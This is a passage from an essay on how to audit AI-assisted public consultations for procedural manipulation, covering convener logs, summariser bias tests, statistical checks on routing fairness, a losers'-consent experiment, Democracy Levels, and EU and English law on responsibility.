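The discarded drafts matter most for judging intent. A convener who ran a summary once and liked it may have been lucky, but one who ran it twenty times and published the only favourable version chose that result deliberately. Conveners have the least reason to keep these records, so the software should save them automatically, somewhere the convener can't edit them. Because the logs also reveal individuals' opinions, an auditor may have to read them in confidence.

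Removing responses judged fraudulent can by itself reverse a consultation's result. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) relays press coverage of a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 UK consultation on restricting disposable vapes. The health department judged 76 per cent of the 118,756 responses fraudulent, and almost all of those opposed the plans. Of the valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported them. If all the responses judged fraudulent opposed the plans, support among all responses was about 19 per cent.

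That was fraud by people outside the department, not procedural manipulation, and the department was right to remove fake responses. But the filter also turned a large majority against the government's plans into a large majority for them. Outsiders can trust a filter with that much power only if they can see its criteria and check that it treated both sides alike.

### Rerunning the analysis

With these records, an auditor can repeat the analysis under many reasonable settings. Three counting rules, four thresholds for merging similar statements, five list lengths and three models make 180 combinations. If the chosen plan wins in 170 of them, the convener's choices hardly mattered, but if it wins in only nine, the result depends heavily on procedure and the convener's settings were unusual. Gelauff's recomputation of Polis maps was a small version of this test. The auditor should list the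 combinations before running any, or the audit will also be open to manipulation.

Using one of the nine does not prove intent, because the convener may have kept the software's defaults. Intent is more likely if she changed the defaults after the votes came in, and more likely still if the log contains a series of trial runs that ended when her plan won.

Swapping the model that writes the summaries is informative mainly when the summaries differ, because models that agree may share a bias. Zaghouani recommends that people, not models, judge whether a text represents participants, citing research in which models overrated other models' answers.

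An auditor can test whether the order of the comments affects a model's summary by shuffling them. For example, the auditor might have the model summarise the same comments in 50 random orders and count how many summaries mention an objection about cost. If 25 do, the published summary was about as likely to omit the objection as to include it. Summaries can also vary when the order stays the same, so the auditor needs repeated runs in the original order for comparison.

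Auditors can also plant minority views in a copy of the data and check whether the tool's summary includes them. They should plant equally rare views from the majority side for comparison, because a short summary will drop some rare points whoever makes them. Ten planted views are too few to detect a modest fault reliably, since a tool that drops one view in ten would still keep all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

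Zaghouani proposes the reverse, removing a contribution and regenerating the text to see which clauses change. Combined with a measure of similarity, this would let a participant ask what her comment influenced, or why a clause is there. The design is untested, and it could miss the influence of popular views. If 50 people made the same point, removing any one comment may change nothing, so each would seem to have had no influence. The auditor would have to remove all 50 together.

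### How many exposures it takes to find a tilt

Suppose two sides submit the same number of statements, and the routing rule is supposed to give each side half the exposures, counting one exposure each time a participant sees a statement. An auditor wants to know whether one side is getting 55 per cent.

Even a fair system will not split the places exactly in half. With *n* independent exposures, one side's share varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. A test at the usual 5 per cent significance level raises an alarm when the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half, so it gives a false alarm for about one fair system in twenty. For the test to catch a true share of 55 per cent four times in five, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, 55 per cent has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the alarm point. The two distances add up to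 2.8 standard deviations, which must equal the five-point tilt:

2.8 × 0.5/√*n* = 0.05, so √*n* = 28 and *n* = 784

A slightly more exact calculation also gives about 780. With that many exposures, the alarm sounds when one side gets 418 or more. Smaller tilts need far larger logs:

| True share of one side | Independent exposures needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
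| 51% | about 19,600 |

With only 100 exposures, the test would miss a 55 per cent share more than four times in five, so a clean result from a small consultation is weak evidence that it was fair. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of consultations audited, reaching 64 per cent when an auditor tests 20 fair ones.

Real exposures are rarely independent. The software may prioritize a new statement for an hour, so that everyone who arrives in that hour sees it, or it may choose a person's next statement based on their earlier votes. Correlated exposures carry less information than independent ones. In the extreme case, if 39 people all see the same 20 statements, the log contains 780 exposures but only 20 independent choices.

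A standard correction multiplies the number of exposures needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of exposures per person and *r* is the correlation between them. If each person sees 20 statements and the correlation is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and the auditor needs about 1,520 exposures. This accounts for correlation between one person's exposures, but not between those of different people who see the same new statement. An auditor who has the routing rule can avoid these formulas by simulating it thousands of times on the same participants and counting how often it produces a tilt as large as the real one.

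The simulation also provides the right baseline, which may not be 50 per cent. Polis's formula favours statements that people agree with, so it should give the more popular side extra places. If the log matches the published rule, any unfairness comes from the rule itself, which everybody can see. Otherwise, someone has made a mistake or interfered.

### Letting participants correct the account

An auditor can check what the software did with a comment, but the commenter knows best what she meant. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that lets participants challenge and refine its analysis of what they said. They record their small-group conversations on their phones, and the software transcribes the recordings, identifies themes and can produce an analysis before anyone leaves.

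The company claims nearly 3,000 projects in two years, including work for Amsterdam and Vienna. Those figures don't show how often people correct the analysis or whether their corrections change what officials read. Consultation Guru also cautions that describing an unrepresentative group more accurately doesn't make it representative.

Zaghouani would let participants challenge individual clauses of a group statement, with a basic limit of three challenges per person in each round to prevent flooding. Members of under-represented camps would get more. The suggested formula gives 4.8 challenges to someone whose camp makes up 10 per cent of the total and 3.4 to someone whose camp makes up 80 per cent, before rounding. The extra challenges help people whom a summary is more likely to misrepresent, but they also give the convener a reason to care how the software draws the camps.

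Correction works best for errors about a person's own words. In the road consultation with four themes, a resident who opposed the road because of its cost would find her comment correctly filed under "cost". To discover that the list of themes hid a majority against the road, she would need the overall numbers, or an auditor who has them. Correction also depends on people taking the trouble to check how their comments were filed.

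### Why feeling fairly treated is weak evidence

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who lose a decision to accept it as legitimate. In a randomised experiment with 181 US crowd-workers, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested whether AI could strengthen it (*AI and Collective Decisions*, April 2026). Ninety participants first had a 45-minute voice interview with an AI about their lives and their views on work. Separately, 86 of the 181 explored a display that arranged interviewees by their predicted support for a proposal and played clips of them talking. The four resulting groups, of 42 to 48 people each, had the interview, the display, both or neither.

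Participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then saw a decision on each. Every decision went against them by design, because people examine fairness most closely when they lose.

| Measure | Effect of the display, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | +0.77 |
| Trust in the outcome | +0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by it | +0.34 |
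| Sense that their input mattered | +0.29 |
| Support for the policy itself | +0.10, not distinguishable from zero |

An increase of 0.71 standard deviations would lift a typical person above about three quarters of those who had not seen the display. The effects on people's willingness to abide by the decision and their sense that their input mattered are less certain. These estimates are for people who had not taken the interview. Among those who had, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing.

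The researchers had chosen which interviewees each person saw so that the display would match the announced decisions. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. Two people on opposite sides could therefore each see themselves lose the same vote, which no honest count could produce. Trust still went up. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, but after hearing their own recording decided that the profiles were genuine, which was true even though the selection wasn't neutral.

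The researchers had a good scientific reason for this, and they were not testing whether people notice a biased display. But their experiment shows that trust can rise while people look at a selection arranged to produce a particular result. A convener could use the same display to help people understand an honest decision or to make them accept a rigged one, and a satisfaction survey would produce much the same results either way.

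Complaints are no more reliable. One participant in the interview-only group said that when a decision went their way, "they must have listened", but that if it didn't, they wouldn't feel heard. Surveys can show whether people accept a decision, but finding out how the convener reached it requires the records.

### Levels, system cards and certificates

*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power an organisation has actually handed to a public process.

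| Level | What the public process does | What the organisation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The whole decision |
| L1 | Gives advice | Whether to ask, what to ask, and how to interpret the answer |
| L2 | Writes a decision ready to implement | A right to amend or veto it, under a process or criteria set beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | A right to refuse only what is infeasible |
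| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under stated conditions | The choice of those conditions |
| L5 | Also governs when and how to use such processes | Nothing within that area |

The paper places Anthropic's public constitution at about L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's statements. Meta's Community Forums are also at L1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, though it does not aim to represent the public.

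A higher level does not mean less manipulation. At L1, a company that dislikes the answer can ignore it, so it has little need to rig the process. At L3 it has to comply, so it has much more to gain from controlling the question and the software. The paper warns against giving binding power to a process that isn't good enough.

A proposed "democratic system card" would describe a process, assess it against set questions and conclude how much power it deserves. The questions cover how vulnerable the process is to manipulation, whether outsiders can verify how it ran, whether any watchdog is strong enough to hold the organisation to its promises, and how well the process withstands false claims of manipulation. Even an honest convener needs good records, because the losers of a close vote may accuse her of rigging it. However, if the convener fills in the card alone, it gives only her own account.

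In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Weinberg (2026) argues for outside checks on AI tools for deliberation. He says these tools operate in a "near-total standards vacuum", whereas election technology has international monitoring norms. He wants bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization to set minimum requirements for transparency, auditing, data control and the protection of minority voices, which public bodies would have to meet before using a tool. Under his proposal, organisers would also let participants correct AI summaries before any decision-maker saw them.

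His most specific proposal is an independent test of whether a tool preserves dissenting and uncommon views about as well as people summarising without AI. Tools that failed could not be used in public deliberation. The planted-view test would suit this purpose, but the certifying body would first have to measure how much people leave out when they summarise. The standard will be stricter if those people are careful than if they are hurried.

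Outsiders also learn little from a tool's certificate about how a convener will configure it. She could use a certified summariser and still write a loaded question or choose the seed statements. Updates are another weakness, as Polis ran the wrong routing formula for more than a year. Weinberg therefore also wants public bodies to hire staff who can audit algorithms and to make audits a condition of renewing a contract. He writes that these bodies now routinely waive their audit rights or use them badly.

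### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. One category covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. This category excludes systems whose output people do not directly encounter, such as software for organising a campaign.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. According to *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by EPD, a network that promotes democracy, the guidelines' central test is whether influencing voters is the system's purpose, not just a possible effect. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

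The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives examples such as apps that recommend a party, software that targets political adverts, and chatbots that campaign for a candidate. It excludes automatic ballot counting, as well as opinion research that only informs people objectively and transparently. Neither the examples nor the exclusions mention consultation tools. An ordinary consultation is not an election or a referendum, so a tool that maps or summarises the responses probably falls outside the category, though one that a government used to sway voters before a referendum could be covered.

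The category covers procedural manipulation poorly, even in real elections. It might not cover software that privately shows an organiser which order of options would make her favourite win, because voters would never see the output. A test of intent also misses tools that favour one side by accident.

The rules for this category apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amending regulation postponed them by 16 months.

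### What English law requires of a consultation

English judges have developed rules for how public bodies consult people, and these apply whatever technology the body uses. The best known, the Gunning principles, come from a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information and time to respond properly, and conscientiously take the responses into account.

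The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014, in a case about Haringey council's plan to cut support with council tax. The court held that the council's consultation was unlawful because it had not mentioned the alternatives the council had rejected, such as using its reserves, and had implied there were none. The ruling limits one form of agenda control, since a council that hides realistic alternatives risks losing in court even if it counts every response correctly.

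Conscientious consideration does not require a minister to read every response, and ministers have long relied on officials' summaries. An AI summary could serve the same purpose if it includes everything the minister must legally consider. If it omits a substantial objection, the minister can hardly have considered that objection.

Officials also have a duty, named after the 1970s Tameside case, to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) discusses this duty as it applies to officials who act on AI recommendations. A council that used a summariser with a documented bias and never tested it would struggle to show that its steps were reasonable, although courts usually give officials considerable discretion over how far to inquire. Both duties predate AI summaries, so it is uncertain how much checking a court would require.

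People have more specific protection when software makes a decision alone. Since February 2026, those subject to significant automated decisions based on personal data have had the right to receive information, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq explains that these rights do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. Most consultations end with an official's decision, so these rights will usually not apply to them.

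*Policy Squared?* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) examines government proposals to change the consultation rules. These rules bind public bodies, so a company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave generally has no equivalent duty to consider the answers.

### Who is responsible

Suppose a fair process would have found 47 per cent support for a new road. The developer's summariser overstates support by two points, the convener's seed statements add another two, and the council reads that 51 per cent are in favour. The developer and the convener can each truthfully say that their two points alone could not have created a majority. But there would have been no majority if either error were removed, so each was necessary.

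If each error were four points, the council would read 55 per cent, and either party could say that the majority would have existed without its mistake. If we blamed a party only when its mistake changed the result, we would then blame neither, which can't be right. It is better to ask what each party controlled, knew, and should have checked.

| What happened | Developer | Convener |
|---|---|---|
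| The developer knew of a bias and hid it | Answers for concealing a defect | Must correct the result |
| The developer disclosed the bias, but the convener never checked for it | Has given fair warning, though it should still try to fix the tool | Answers for carelessness, and must correct the result |
| The convener found the bias and kept the tool because it helped her side | Answers only for its own part in the defect | Answers for manipulation |
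| The developer secretly tuned the tool to favour one side | Answers for manipulation | Must correct the result |
| Nobody could reasonably have known | Must fix the tool | Must correct the result |

The model has no row or column because it cannot pay compensation, hold a new consultation or answer to voters. If the model picks a counting rule that nobody specified, the convener is responsible for leaving the choice open, and the developer is responsible for any tendency it knew about and did not disclose.

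The convener must correct the result even when she is blameless, because she issued it and can withdraw it. Similarly, under English law, a resident who thinks a consultation was unlawful challenges the public body's decision, not the software supplier, and can win without proving anyone's motive. The public body can then try to recover its costs from the supplier if its contract allows. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that a convening organisation that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use also takes on the provider's obligations under the Act.

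If a convener has no log, outsiders cannot tell whether she was careless or has something to hide. Treating a missing log as proof of manipulation would be unfair to small councils with poor software. But if outsiders have to prove manipulation from records that only the convener could have kept, a dishonest convener gains by deleting them. A reasonable compromise is to presume nothing about the convener's motives but give the result no weight until she can show how she reached it.
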